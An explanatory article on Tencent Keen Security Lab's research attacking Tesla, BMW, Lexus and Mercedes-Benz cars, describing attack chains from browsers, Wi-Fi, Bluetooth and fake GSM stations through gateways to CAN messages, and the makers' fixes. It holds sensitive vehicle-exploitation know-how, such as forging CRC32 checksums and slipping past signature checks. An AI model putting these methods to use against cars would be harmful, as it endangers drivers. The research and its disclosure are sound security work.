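# Tencent Keen Security Lab's hacking of Tesla, BMW, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz cars

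## Who is Keen Lab, and how can a car be attacked through its network?

Tencent Keen Security Lab, or Keen Lab, is a computer-security research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent. Between 2016 and 2021, its researchers hacked cars from Tesla, BMW, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz, told each maker privately how they had done it, and later published accounts of the work.

The lab's car research became widely known in September 2016, when it released a video of its researchers applying the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S from a distance. According to Reuters' *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016), they also switched on the wipers and opened the trunk, and they believed they were the first to take remote control of a Tesla through its CAN bus, the shared wiring that links a car's computers. Tesla sent out a fix over the air within ten days of hearing about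 the flaws. It called the risk to customers "very low" because the attack worked only while the car's web browser was in use and a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot was close by.

Keen Lab's work had a precedent in 2015, when two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took remote control of a Jeep travelling at high speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million US vehicles to repair the software. According to Reuters, interest in car hacking surged after that recall.

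Six publications contain the main results of Keen Lab's work on cars. They include the lab's *New Vehicle Security Research by KeenLab*, on BMW, and its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*.

| Published | Car | What the lab showed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2016 | Tesla Model S | Remote control of brakes, wipers and trunk |
| 27 July 2017 | Tesla Model X | A second remote attack, after Tesla's 2016 fixes |
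| 22 May 2018 | Several BMW series | 14 flaws, and workshop commands sent into the car remotely |
| 2019 | Tesla Model S with Autopilot | Steering by gamepad; images and road stickers that misled the camera software |
| 30 March 2020 | Lexus NX300 (2017 model) | A Bluetooth attack that ended in physical actions by the car |
| 12 May 2021 | Mercedes-Benz cars with the MBUX infotainment system | Remote access to the computer behind the central screen |

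### From KeenTeam to Tencent

The lab grew out of KeenTeam, a Shanghai group that Wang Qi, a former Microsoft employee, founded in 2011. Microsoft, Google and Tencent hired the group to look for security holes in software, according to VICE's *Meet the Keen Team*, a profile from about 2015. The group became known through Pwn2Own, a yearly contest that pays hackers for breaking into widely used programs within a time limit. At that year's contest, one KeenTeam member and a Tencent manager broke into Adobe Reader in about a minute and Adobe Flash in 30 seconds. Contestants spend weeks or months preparing their attacks beforehand, so these times don't reflect the full effort. Before the 2014 contest, another member, Chen Liang, shut himself in a rented room for two months to study his targets' code. Wang told VICE that the group mainly searched for faults by writing programs that tested systems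 automatically.

KeenTeam became Keen Security Lab, a part of Tencent Security, in January 2016. By its own account, the lab won eight Pwn2Own titles over four consecutive years. It continued to specialize in phones as well as cars. Leng (2016) reported in *Chinese hackers win US$215,000 for cracking Google Nexus, iPhones at global competition* that the lab won the mobile version of the contest in Tokyo, a month after the Tesla video.

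The lab dates its car research to 2015, before it took its present name. Much of the team's earlier skill carried over to cars. Two of KeenTeam's award nominations in 2015 were for "privilege escalation", which means turning limited access to a machine into full control of it. The computer behind a car's central screen is often an ordinary machine in this respect; the one in the Lexus, for example, runs Linux.

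When BMW gave the team a research award in 2018, Samuel Lv was the lab's director and Sen Nie was its lead researcher for vehicles and other connected devices, according to Urban's report for BMW, *First-ever BMW Group Digitalization and IT Research Award*. Shi Wu, also known as "Wushi", is the group's veteran. He was nominated for a lifetime achievement award in 2015 for ten years of security research.

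The series of reports on particular makers ended with Mercedes-Benz, and the newest post on the lab's English blog is from May 2021. The lab kept studying cars, however. Sen Nie and Shi Wu co-wrote *Revisiting Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Jing, Cai and colleagues, 2024), for which the team interviewed people working in car security, built a tool that works out multi-stage attack paths through a vehicle's network, and tried it on five real vehicles.

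Since then the lab has mostly published work on software in general. Its Chinese-language blog has two posts from 2025, one in August and one in December, each analysing a newly found flaw. The December post covers React2Shell, which lets an attacker run code on a web server. As of June 2026, the blog had no newer posts. The conference profile of Qiyi Tang, a researcher at the lab, lists three papers from 2025 on analysing software. Two of them are about compiled programs, which are in the machine-readable form that customers receive.

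One of those papers, *KEENHash* (2025), is a fair example of the direction. Its method translates a compiled program back into something like source code, uses a large language model to turn each function into a list of numbers that reflects what the function does, and condenses those lists into a fingerprint of the whole program. An analyst can then compare one program with a very large collection of others. Private testing for carmakers would not appear on a blog or in a conference programme, so the public record may understate how much car work the lab still does.

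### One unlock request, from the phone to the door

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function, such as the brakes, the doors or the steering. Makers arrange the parts differently; this section follows the layout Tencent Keen Security Lab described for the Lexus NX300. To illustrate how the parts work together, suppose a driver taps "unlock" in the maker's phone app.

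The app sends the request over the internet to the maker's servers, which check that the account belongs to the car. The servers pass it through the mobile network to the telematics unit, a box with the car's own mobile connection. Makers use this unit for emergency calls and remote services, and some call it a T-Box. The unit can also send data back to the servers. In a Lexus, for example, it can query ECUs for the state of the engine or the doors and upload the results.

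The telematics unit then has to send a message to the doors, but no wire connects them directly. A car has several CAN buses, each serving one group of ECUs. The Lexus has separate buses for infotainment, body electronics, the chassis, the powertrain and the workshop's diagnostic socket. An ECU called the gateway joins them and controls which messages pass from one to another. The telematics unit puts its message on the infotainment bus, the gateway forwards it to the body bus, and the door ECU releases the locks.

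The head unit, the computer behind the central screen, runs navigation, media, Bluetooth and often a web browser. In the Lexus, it shares the infotainment bus with the telematics unit, which provides its internet connection.

The app therefore needs a path from the internet to the door locks. A carmaker that sells remote services has to keep that path open, so it relies heavily on the gateway to restrict what travels along it.

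### What a CAN message contains

A message in the classic CAN format consists of an identifier, a count of the data bytes, up to eight bytes of data, a checksum and a few control bits. The basic identifier is 11 bits long, which allows 2,048 values. It labels the content of the message, such as wheel speed or a lock command, and sets its priority. If two ECUs start to transmit at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes through and the other waits. No field identifies the sender. Every ECU on the bus receives every message and picks out the ones it needs by their identifiers.

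The checksum detects damage from electrical noise, but it does not protect against forgery. The sender computes it from the rest of the message using a public formula, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. Since the formula involves no secret, anyone who can transmit on the bus can produce a correct checksum for any message. If an intruder sends the identifier and data of a genuine unlock command, the door ECU receives the same bits as it would from the real source and cannot detect the forgery.

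A cryptographic code computed with a secret key would solve this, but a common full-length code takes 16 bytes, twice the size of the data field in a classic CAN message. Carmakers that want authenticated messages have to shorten the code or move to newer versions of CAN with longer messages.

A forged message on the bus, such as a false wheel speed, competes with the true ones that the genuine ECU keeps broadcasting, often many times a second. The attacker also has to work out what most identifiers mean, because their meanings are specific to the carmaker.

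Diagnostic messages avoid much of this trouble. They are commands in UDS, the standard protocol that workshops use to read, reset, test or reprogram an ECU. To test a door lock, for example, a mechanic sends a command to operate it, and the ECU carries it out. Carmakers can protect these commands by requiring authentication with a secret first, or by having the ECU refuse them while the car is moving. On the Lexus, the ECU for the car's body functions accepted some of these commands without authentication.

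### Four steps from a radio signal to a moving part

Keen Lab's attacks on cars share a pattern of four steps:

1. Enter through a wireless or physical interface.
2. Gain root access to the computer behind it.
3. Get past the gateway or a message filter.
4. Send messages that ECUs act on.

Security researchers call such a series an attack chain, because each flaw gives the access that the next one needs.

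A connected car can be attacked in many ways. In the BMWs, Tencent Keen Security Lab examined the mobile connection, BMW's remote services, Bluetooth, USB and the diagnostic socket, among others. Each uses a program to interpret data from outside, and a mistake in that program can be enough to let an attacker in. In one common mistake, the program copies incoming data into a space too small to hold it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can exploit this by crafting input that makes the computer run their instructions.

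Those instructions start with the same rights as the faulty program. A well-designed system limits these rights so that a browser, for example, can't replace the operating system. An attacker who enters through a restricted program usually needs another flaw to gain root access, which is full control of the operating system. This step is called privilege escalation, and KeenTeam had practised it on PCs and phones. In the Lexus, the Bluetooth service already ran with root rights, so breaking into it gave the lab full control without this step.

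An attacker who controls the head unit does not yet control the car, because the gateway, or a filter inside the head unit, should block any message that the head unit has no reason to send. In the BMWs, the lab found ways to pass diagnostic messages through the gateway. In the Lexus, the filter ran on a separate circuit board. The compromised computer normally installed updates, so the researchers used it to replace the board's software with their own version.

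The usual defence against that kind of replacement is code signing, in which the car checks cryptographically that software comes from the maker before installing or running it. The maker computes a short digest of the software and signs it with a private key that never leaves the company. The car holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Any change to the software changes the digest, so the check fails. Code signing protects only the components that enforce it, so a strict check on the head unit does little good if the filter board accepts any software.

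With the filter gone, the lab could send any message it chose, and it sent diagnostic messages in the BMW and Lexus research. In the Mercedes-Benz research, however, the lab could change the interior lighting and display images through the head unit, but it demonstrated sending arbitrary CAN messages only from a debug version of the telematics unit.

A carmaker can block an attack chain by fixing any one of the flaws in it. But the others remain in the car, and an attacker who finds a new way in may be able to use them, so the carmaker has good reason to fix them all.

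### What "remote" means

In reports of car hacking, "remote" describes attacks that pose very different risks. At its broadest, it means an attack over the internet or the mobile network, which could in principle let one person reach many cars from any distance.

An attacker can set up a fake mobile base station, a transmitter that imitates an operator's mast, and the car's telematics unit will connect to it. This is possible with older GSM networks because the device has to authenticate itself to the network, but not the other way around. The attacker then controls the car's connection, but can only reach cars within range of the transmitter.

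Bluetooth and Wi-Fi attacks require the attacker's equipment to be even closer to the car. Tencent Keen Security Lab's Lexus attack chain worked only at close range, though the lab called it "remote" and "touch-less" and it needed no action by the driver.

According to BMW's figures, as reported by Urban, nine of the 14 attack scenarios required a physical connection in the car or a position right beside it, and five used the mobile telephone network. The phrase "using the mobile telephone network" does not specify whether the attacker could be on another continent or had to place a transmitter near the car.

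A remote attack may also depend on earlier physical work. With Mercedes-Benz, the lab gained physical access to the head unit first and remote access afterwards. This order is normal in research because taking a unit apart is often the only way to learn how its software works. The risk to other owners depends on whether the finished attack still requires physical access to the car.

### Telling the maker first

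Keen Lab reported its findings under coordinated disclosure, which it calls "responsible disclosure". In this practice, researchers report a flaw privately to the maker and withhold the details until the maker can fix it. BMW had the lab's findings for 86 days before the public summary of May 2018, which left the full technical account for later.

Many of the flaws also have a CVE number, a label from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. It consists of a year and a serial number, and it lets researchers, makers and owners confirm that they mean the same flaw. A maker or researcher can reserve a number before the details are published. The number doesn't indicate how dangerous a flaw is, and counting CVEs can understate the number of flaws, since only seven of the 14 in the BMW research received one.

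Holding back details protects drivers whose cars still lack the fix, but outsiders cannot check the work until the details are published. In March 2020, Toyota was still preparing its countermeasures for Lexus cars, so the lab published only a brief account and planned to release the full report in 2021.

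## How did Keen Lab take remote control of Tesla cars in 2016 and 2017?

Keen Lab published the full details of its first Tesla attack ten months after Tesla fixed the flaws. *Free-Fall*, a paper by Nie, Liu and Du for the July 2017 Black Hat security conference, describes the attack chain from a Wi-Fi signal to the ECUs. They had tested it on a Model S P85 and a Model S P75, each running a build of version 7.1 of Tesla's software. According to *Car Hacking Research*, the statement Keen Lab released with its September 2016 video, the demonstration car was unmodified and had the latest software. The lab thought it "reasonable to assume" that other Tesla models had the same flaws, but it had tried the attack only on versions of the Model S.

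### Getting into the browser

The researchers first found a way to attack the car's web browser, then looked for a way to make a car open their page. Tesla's body shops and charging stations offered a Wi-Fi network called Tesla Guest. Many customers' cars had stored its name and password and rejoined it automatically when in range. The lab could run a network with the same name and password, and those cars would connect to it. If the browser was running, it then reloaded its current page, and the fake network redirected it to the lab's page without the driver doing anything.

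The lab wrote that it could also break into the car over the mobile network, which would have allowed an attack from much farther away. Nie and colleagues worked out the Wi-Fi attack in detail, but their only support for the mobile one was their belief that a driver might follow a deceptive link or mistype a web address.

The browser used an old version of WebKit, the software that interprets web pages and runs the small programs in them. The lab combined two flaws in it. One was in the function that sorts lists. WebKit lets a page supply its own rule for comparing two items, and the lab's rule moved the list to another place in memory halfway through the sort. WebKit kept writing to the old place, which by then held something else. The other flaw, which KeenTeam had discovered years earlier, made WebKit treat a small object as a type more than twice its size, and so read memory beyond the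 object's end. The researchers used the second flaw to read memory and the first to corrupt it in a controlled way, which let them run their own program on the head unit. This took some effort because they had no copy of Tesla's browser to study and no debugging tools, but they described the result as very stable.

### From the browser to the other computers

Tesla used AppArmor and a firewall to contain the browser if it was hijacked. AppArmor is a Linux feature that restricts which files each program can use and what actions it can take, and the firewall blocked most traffic from the browser to the car's other computers.

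The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces such limits. Tesla used an old kernel with a flaw known since 2013. When a program asks the kernel to copy data to or from the program's memory, the kernel should check that the address belongs to the program. Tesla's kernel skipped this check, so any program could read and rewrite the kernel's own memory. Nie and colleagues wrote that they "were shocked" to find the flaw still there. They used it to switch off AppArmor and gain root access.

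From the head unit they moved on to three other computers:

- The instrument cluster, behind the steering wheel, accepted a root login from the head unit without a password.
- The wireless module, which handles Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, let anyone on the internal network log in.
- The gateway did ask for a password, but it was a simple, fixed one, and the researchers read it out of the gateway's own software.

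Tesla protected one account on the head unit better, by having its servers send the car a new random password every 24 hours. However, the head unit saved an unencrypted copy on the instrument cluster, so an attacker who had access to the cluster could have used the password to get into the head unit.

### Why a checksum could not protect the gateway

To send whatever CAN messages it liked, the lab needed to replace the gateway's software. Tesla's update process used two files on a memory card attached to the gateway. One was the updater, a program that the gateway loaded and ran. The other was a package of new software for the ECUs, including the gateway itself. The gateway accepted any updater with the right format and a correct checksum.

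The checksum was a CRC32, a 32-bit number. A forger can recompute it after changing the contents, just as they can with the checksum in a CAN message.

Storing the original checksum somewhere safe would not have helped much. CRC32 is linear, which means that in a file of a given length, flipping a particular bit always changes the same bits of the checksum, whatever else the file contains. A forger can therefore calculate a few filler bytes that restore an altered file's original checksum. Tesla's updater file had a free field for notes where these bytes could go. A digital signature prevents both attacks, because only the holder of the private key can make a new signature, and there is no practical way to find a second file that matches the old one.

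The lab altered the updater so that it skipped its checks on the package, then used it to install gateway software with a back door. The change would survive a restart.

### Effects on a parked and a moving car

Tesla's original gateway software forwarded some requests from the head unit, such as unlocking the doors. It also had a diagnostic function that could send arbitrary CAN messages, but not while the car was being driven. Another diagnostic function worked at all times, so the researchers swapped the two functions.

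Some ECUs read the car's speed from the CAN bus and rejected dangerous requests when it was high. But they relied on the gateway to pass speed messages from one bus to another, and the lab's modified gateway could block those messages. The lab could then open the trunk or disable the automatic door locks at high speed.

In the video, the researchers opened the sunroof, unlocked the doors and controlled some of the lights while the car was parked. While it was moving, one of them turned on the wipers and opened the trunk from a laptop inside the car, according to Gephardt Daily's *Tesla makes security fixes after Model S remotely hacked*. International Business Times reported that a researcher also applied the brakes from 12 miles (19 km) away. By Tesla's account, the car would first have had to join a malicious hotspot close by, so the figure does not mean that the lab could target any Tesla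 within 12 miles.

*Free-Fall* also describes an experiment on the Bosch ECU for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The right diagnostic message puts an ECU into a programming mode, in which it stops its normal work and waits for new software. The researchers first tried this on the parking brake's ECU, with no bad effect on braking or steering. When they did it to the stability-control ECU at low speed, the speed display stopped updating, a warning about the anti-lock brakes came on, and the car lost power assistance for both steering and brakes. A driver could still steer and stop, but with more effort. Nie and colleagues called this a potential safety issue. In Keen Security Lab's slides for the same talk, also titled *Free-Fall*, they said only that the method had "partially worked".

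The instrument cluster's ECU also protected diagnostic messages poorly. Before it accepts privileged commands, it is supposed to send a random number, and the workshop tool has to reply with a value computed from that number by a secret method. But the ECU always sent the same number, so the correct reply never changed, and the researchers could record it once during an update and reuse it.

### Tesla's response

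Tesla's ten-day update, version 7.1 (2.36.31), came out on 18 September 2016. CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, a US government advisory from late 2016, listed all earlier versions as affected if the browser was enabled. It rated the gateway flaw 6.8 out of 10 for severity and said a working attack would be difficult to build because it needed a browser flaw, a way to gain higher privileges and custom gateway software.

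Besides fixing the flaws, Tesla tightened the limits on the browser. A hijacked browser could no longer read information about other programs, and it lost access to the folders where an attacker might save and run a program. Tesla also fixed the known flaws in its old kernel and later replaced it with a much newer one, Linux 4.4.35. That build dates from March 2017, so it came after the ten-day update. The new kernel blocked its own access to the memory of ordinary programs, which prevents the common trick of making a kernel run code an attacker has placed there.

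The third measure was code signing. Many ECUs are too small to check a signature easily, so Tesla had the gateway and the updater do it. The head unit sends both update files to the gateway. The gateway checks the updater's signature and, if it is valid, runs the updater. The updater then checks the signature on each ECU's new software and installs the software with diagnostic messages.

This was a reasonable way to add signatures to cars already on the road, but it made the gateway's first check critical, because an attacker who could start a forged updater could leave out all the later checks.

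### The second attack, in 2017

The lab found a way to do this, told Tesla in June 2017, and showed the results at Black Hat in July. Shen (2017) reported that the researchers could remotely open a Model X's doors and trunk and control its brakes and lights. Tesla said the demonstration "wasn't easy to do" because of the company's recent improvements, according to Xinhua (2017).

Keen Security Lab published its technical account a year later, in *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs of Tesla*. The paper supports Tesla's account of the kernel, but less so its account of the browser, which still reported the same old WebKit version as in 2016. The lab got in through another memory flaw in WebKit, which kept using a piece of memory after releasing it.

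The kernel took more work to attack, and the researchers used a flaw they found in the software that manages memory for the Nvidia graphics chip. When a certain request failed partway, the clean-up code subtracted one from a counter, and an attacker could choose where in memory the subtraction happened. By repeating it, the lab could shift an entry in the kernel's table of functions until it pointed to code useful for the attack. The new kernel blocked code in an ordinary program's memory from running with kernel privileges, so they used fragments of code already in the kernel. These were easier to find because the kernel's memory layout stayed the same each time it started.

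#### How the lab got around code signing

The researchers examined how the gateway handled files rather than attacking its cryptography. One service on the gateway could write and rename files on the memory card, but it blocked the use of the filename reserved for the updater. Another service checked a file's signature and gave the file the reserved name if the signature was valid. When the gateway restarted, its startup program checked only the old checksum before running whatever file had that name.

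The gateway therefore relied only on a file's name to tell whether the file had passed the signature check. The service that protected the reserved name blocked only exact matches, but the software that saved files cleaned up their names first. A slightly altered name could get past this comparison and become the reserved name when the file was saved. The lab could then restart the gateway and have it run a forged updater.

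Checking the signature again at startup would have stopped this attack. The lab suggested that Tesla had not changed the startup program because a failed update to it can leave a car unusable, and because without protection built into the chip, an attacker might still get in through the gateway's other software.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) described how other researchers got past the gateway's signature check on a later Tesla, the Model 3, through a mistake in how the update process handled errors. Like Keen Lab, they first needed control of the infotainment computer.

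#### The Model X light show

The Model X has a hidden feature, or "Easter egg", that moves the car's doors and flashes its lights to music. The lab used this feature to show that it could control many ECUs at once. Nine body-control ECUs, including those for the doors, follow a timing signal from the front body controller and a table in which each entry has a type of part, an action and a time in milliseconds.

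Normally the driver starts the show by holding down a button on the central screen, and the car checks for the key fob first. The lab changed the head unit's software to imitate the button press. It also changed the central body controller's software to bypass the key check and use a new, longer table. In *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), the lab pointed out that the entertaining result was technically arbitrary remote control of several ECUs at once.

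#### The Autopilot computer

The lab reached the Autopilot computer, which processes camera images and sends driving commands, by a route that did not depend on the gateway. The head unit and the Autopilot computer share an internal network, and the Autopilot computer ran an update service that accepted commands over that network. One command, apparently meant for the factory, let the sender change the service's settings, including which files it would offer to other computers. The lab used this command to make the service offer a file containing an access code, which also worked as a password for running commands as root.

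In *Over-the-Air*, the announcement of the Black Hat talk, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote that they believed this was the first public demonstration of hacking an Autopilot module. The hack worked on version 17.17.4 of the software. The flaw had existed for less than a month when Tesla removed it in mid-2017, so few other people had a chance to find it. Root access to this computer did not yet let the lab drive the car. The lab steered a Tesla with a gamepad only in later work, on newer software.

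#### The fixes

Tesla sent out fixes over the air in July 2017, and the lab advised owners to make sure they had version 8.1 (17.26.0) or later. By Tesla's count, most of the cars in active use had received the update by the time the lab announced the attack. Tesla also made the internal firewall stricter, stopped using the access codes as passwords, and prevented cars from going back to older software. Blocking downgrades closes a gap that code signing leaves open, because an old version with known flaws still carries a valid signature.

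### The wireless module

In January 2020 the lab published two more flaws, both in the Model S's wireless module. The attack did not use the browser. Keen Security Lab's *Exploiting Wifi Stack on Tesla Model S* (2020) describes how an attacker within radio range could send malformed packets from an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter to a car that had joined a network.

The first flaw was an arithmetic mistake in the Marvell Wi-Fi chip. The chip calculated how much of a packet to copy by subtracting four bytes from the packet's length. If the packet was three bytes long, the result was minus one. The chip couldn't represent a negative length, so it treated the result as about 4.3 billion and began overwriting its own memory. By filling that memory with suitable data beforehand, the lab could take control of the chip about 25% of the time.

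The second flaw was in the module's Linux system, which did not check the size of the chip's replies. The hijacked chip faked a lost connection, waited for Linux to reconnect, and sent an oversized reply that contained the lab's code. The whole attack succeeded about 10% of the time, and gave the lab control of the wireless module, which carries the head unit's Wi-Fi traffic. An attacker would still have needed further flaws in the head unit and gateway to reach the brakes or doors.

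The lab reported both flaws in March 2019. Tesla fixed them in version 2019.36.2, and Marvell also issued a fix. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-13582 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws, the vulnerable chip software was in Model S and Model X cars built before March 2018.

Researchers have since found a shorter path from a radio signal to a Tesla's CAN bus. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in how the Model 3 handled replies from its tyre-pressure system. A nearby attacker could use this flaw to send arbitrary CAN messages without logging in. Tesla fixed the flaw in version 2024.14.

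### Have criminals used these attacks?

In its 2016 advisory, CISA reported no known public exploits for the gateway flaw, but a criminal group could have kept one private, and the advisory predates the 2017 attack. A stronger reason to doubt that thieves used either exploit chain is that a specialist team took several months to build the first, and Tesla's updates broke both within weeks.

Thieves also have easier methods. *AutoGuardX* (2025), a paper that proposes a security system for connected cars, lists the common ones as relaying the signal from the owner's key fob, plugging a device into the diagnostic socket, and injecting messages into the CAN bus, often through wiring near the front bumper. Injecting messages exploits the same weakness as the final step of Keen Lab's attacks, which is that ECUs cannot verify who sent a message. But a thief standing next to the car can connect to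 the wiring directly, without first breaking into the browser, the kernel or the gateway.

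## What did Keen Lab find in BMW, Lexus and Mercedes-Benz cars, and how did the makers respond?

Keen Lab began testing BMWs in early 2017, before it had finished its second Tesla attack. By February 2018 it had found a total of 14 flaws in the head unit, the telematics unit and the gateway. It tested an i3 built in 2017, an X1 and a 525Li from 2016, and a 730Li from 2012.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Assessment of BMW Cars*, a summary from May 2018, listed the flaws but withheld most of the details. Cai, Wang and Zhang published those details in *0-days & Mitigations* in August 2019, with contributions from two BMW employees. They could not say exactly which models were vulnerable, because BMW fitted different parts and software versions to different cars. The flaws in the telematics unit affected cars from 2012 or later that had the unit.

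BMW counted five attack scenarios over the mobile network and nine that were physical or close-range, while the lab marked six flaws as "remote", including one in Bluetooth. The figures match if BMW put the Bluetooth flaw among its nine. The other eight would be four flaws in the handling of USB devices, two that required physical access to a unit, and two in the gateway, which an attacker could reach only through another component. The Bluetooth flaw did not give the lab control of anything, but a malformed packet could crash the head unit's Bluetooth software and make the unit restart if it was in pairing mode.

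### Breaking into BMW's head unit

To attack over the mobile network, the lab built a fake GSM base station from a software-defined radio and free software. The head unit connects to the internet through the telematics unit, so once the telematics unit had joined the fake network, the lab could read and alter much of the head unit's traffic.

The head unit regularly checked a BMW server for instructions over HTTP, which doesn't encrypt traffic or verify the server's identity. The lab could therefore answer in the server's place and tell the head unit to download new settings. The head unit checked the settings file only with an MD5 hash, which a forger can recompute, as with Tesla's checksum. The settings included the web addresses of BMW's online services, and the lab could intercept those services by changing the secure addresses to insecure ones.

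It then attacked the browser that displays them. This browser had the same list-sorting flaw that the lab had used against Tesla in 2016.

The lab used a flaw in the head unit's diagnostic service to get from the browser to root access. BMW's workshop software could send the service a short, digitally signed script. The service saved the script in a file, checked the signature and ran the file. But it could handle two sessions at once, and both used the same file. The lab sent a genuine script in one session and used the other to replace it between the check and the run. Tesla's gateway had a related weakness in 2017.

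Someone inside the car could exploit the same flaw without a radio connection by plugging an ordinary USB network adapter into the head unit, which did not restrict such adapters. This gave them access to the diagnostic service. The lab also found flaws in how the head unit read map updates from a USB stick.

### Commands by text message

The remote attack on the head unit worked only when the driver used BMW's online services, but the attack on the telematics unit needed no action by the driver.

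BMW designed its remote services to work in two stages. When a customer taps "unlock" in the app, BMW's server sends the car a text message to wake it up. The message should do nothing else, because it has little room for security data. The car then opens an HTTPS connection, which lets it verify that it is talking to BMW, and downloads the command. BMW had already had to fix this second stage once, after a study by the German motoring club ADAC found that BMW sent the commands over plain HTTP.

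The telematics unit's software put incoming text messages in the same queue as messages from the server, so it also carried out full commands that arrived by text. To forge a command, Keen Lab needed the message format, the encryption keys and the car's identification number. It worked out the format from the unit's software, which also contained the keys. In some markets the identification number is visible through the windscreen. The forged commands let the lab unlock the doors, sound the horn and flash the lights.

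The lab sent its messages through the fake base station, so it did not need to know the car's phone number. Cai and colleagues described how an attacker could instead use a fake station to learn the number, then send texts through the normal network. The attacker would then have to be near the car only once.

### A flaw inside the signature check

A text message could also make the telematics unit download a new configuration file. The unit downloaded the file over HTTP, so the lab could replace it, but the lab could not forge its digital signature.

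The unit received this signature as text, with two characters for each byte. Before verifying it, the unit converted the text back into bytes and stored them in a fixed-size block of memory without checking that they would fit. Although the cryptography was sound, an overlong signature overwrote neighbouring memory before the unit could reject it. The lab used this flaw to run its own code on the unit's modem processor.

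### Through the gateway at driving speed

When the car is parked, the telematics unit can collect data for BMW by sending a stored list of diagnostic messages to the ECUs through the gateway. After taking over the unit, the lab could put its own messages in the list. The lab could also send diagnostic messages from the head unit.

BMW had restricted the diagnostic commands these two units could send, but the lab found it could still use standard commands to reset several ECUs, which made their functions temporarily unavailable. It could also reset the whole car with a single broadcast message.

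Such commands should not work on the road, yet most ECUs still answered diagnostic messages at normal driving speed, which the lab confirmed on the i3. Some functions were restricted by speed. For example, the lab could move the driver's seat only below 6 km/h. The lab did not report steering or braking a BMW, so its results show that an attacker could dangerously disrupt a moving car, but not that an attacker could drive it.

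The lab estimated that with an amplifier the attack could work from hundreds of metres away, even on a moving car. The lab does not seem to have measured this, as Urban reported that all the tests took place in a controlled environment on its own premises.

### BMW's fix

BMW confirmed all the flaws 12 days after receiving the report. Its engineers set up their own GSM base station in a test chamber, and its suppliers traced the faults in their source code. BMW rated the forged text messages the most critical problem and designed a fix that could reach every affected car quickly.

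BMW could change the cars' settings remotely, but installing new software on the units required a dealer visit or a USB stick. BMW therefore used an existing setting. Each car stores a record of the remote services its owner has bought, and the telematics unit blocks any service marked as off in that record. BMW switched all of these services off by default, including for paying customers.

Now, when a customer taps "unlock", BMW's server first has the car download a new configuration over HTTPS that enables only unlocking. The car then fetches the command and opens the doors as before, and the server switches the service off. A forged text message would work only if it requested the same service during the short time that it is on.

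This was a workaround, because a telematics unit with the old software could still accept commands by text, but it protected cars whose owners never visited a dealer. BMW began sending out the remote measures in mid-April 2018 and finished in August, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *0-Days & Mitigations*, the slides for the 2019 talk. Tesla took only ten days in 2016, when it could replace the faulty software over the air.

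### Lexus: an attack before pairing

The lab studied one Lexus, a 2017 NX300, and found two Bluetooth flaws in the code that sets up a connection before two devices pair. One let the lab read past the end of a block of memory, and the other let it write past the end. An attacker needed no PIN, only the car's Bluetooth address, which a common radio tool could pick up if a phone had paired with the car before.

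The head unit did not verify its software at startup, so the lab's code could stay there permanently. The code could also make the head unit join the lab's Wi-Fi hotspot, which gave the researchers a more convenient connection. They then installed their own software on the board that filtered CAN messages, and they sent diagnostic messages to the main body ECU.

Tencent Keen Security Lab wrote in *Experimental Security Assessment on Lexus Cars* that this could cause "some unexpected, physical actions", but did not name them. Lexus's owner, Toyota (2020), acknowledged that an attacker could operate "certain vehicle functions" but said that the findings "do not control steering, braking, or throttle". Both statements can be true, since the body ECU manages functions such as the doors and lights.

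However, Toyota's statement covered only the attack that Keen Lab had shown it, so it does not rule out a different attack from the same head unit reaching the brakes. *A vulnerability in TOYOTA MOTOR's DCU (Display Control Unit)*, an entry in JVN, a Japanese database of software flaws, states more broadly that critical controls "such as driving, turning, and stopping are not affected", and attributes this to Toyota. JVN's analysts also relied on Toyota's word when they rated the effect on the car's availability as low, so their overall severity score of 8.2 out of 10 is not an independent check on the claim.

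Toyota considered a real attack unlikely because it would take expertise, a special tool and a long time close to the car. JVN lists seven affected Lexus and Toyota models, including the Camry and Sienna, built for markets outside Japan between October 2016 and October 2019. It also links the flaw to BlueBorne, a group of Bluetooth flaws made public in September 2017. Toyota therefore seems to have kept fitting vulnerable units for about two years after that.

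By March 2020, Toyota had fixed the cars it was building and offered an update for those already sold. The lab planned to publish a full report in 2021 but seems never to have done so. When it cited its Lexus work in May 2021, it referred only to the short account from 2020.

### Mercedes-Benz: one attack on a bench and another on a car

Keen Lab published its full Mercedes-Benz report in May 2021, alongside the summary in *Experimental Security Assessment of Mercedes-Benz Cars*. The research covered MBUX, the infotainment system that Mercedes introduced in the A-Class in 2018. The lab bought second-hand parts, including four head units, and wired them together on a test bench. It also tested an A200L built in 2019.

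The first attack required taking a head unit apart. The researchers removed its radio board and soldered a network cable in its place, so that the main computer treated their PC as the missing board. This gave them access to an audio-control service with five flaws, most of which occurred because the service used a length or count from an incoming message without checking it. A thief could use this attack to unlock a stolen head unit, which otherwise stays in an anti-theft mode outside its original car.

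The second attack worked on the complete car. Someone had to open a malicious page in the car's browser, where a flaw in the JavaScript engine let the lab run its own code. The lab then gained root access through an outdated Linux kernel. The list of flaws in Tencent Keen Security Lab's full report shows that this attack used none of the five CVEs that news coverage emphasised, three of which cover the audio-control flaws and two the telematics unit. The five CVEs are therefore a poor guide to the danger to a car on the road, and also to the number of flaws, since the list has 13 entries.

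Even with root access, the lab could not send arbitrary CAN messages from the head unit, because a separate chip handled them and the gateway filtered outgoing messages. The researchers recorded the internal commands the head unit issued during voice control and replayed them to switch the ambient and reading lights on and off and open the sunshade cover. They also displayed their own images on the screen. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Find Exploitable Bugs in Mercedes-Benz Cars* reported that they did not gain access to steering or braking.

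#### What did not work

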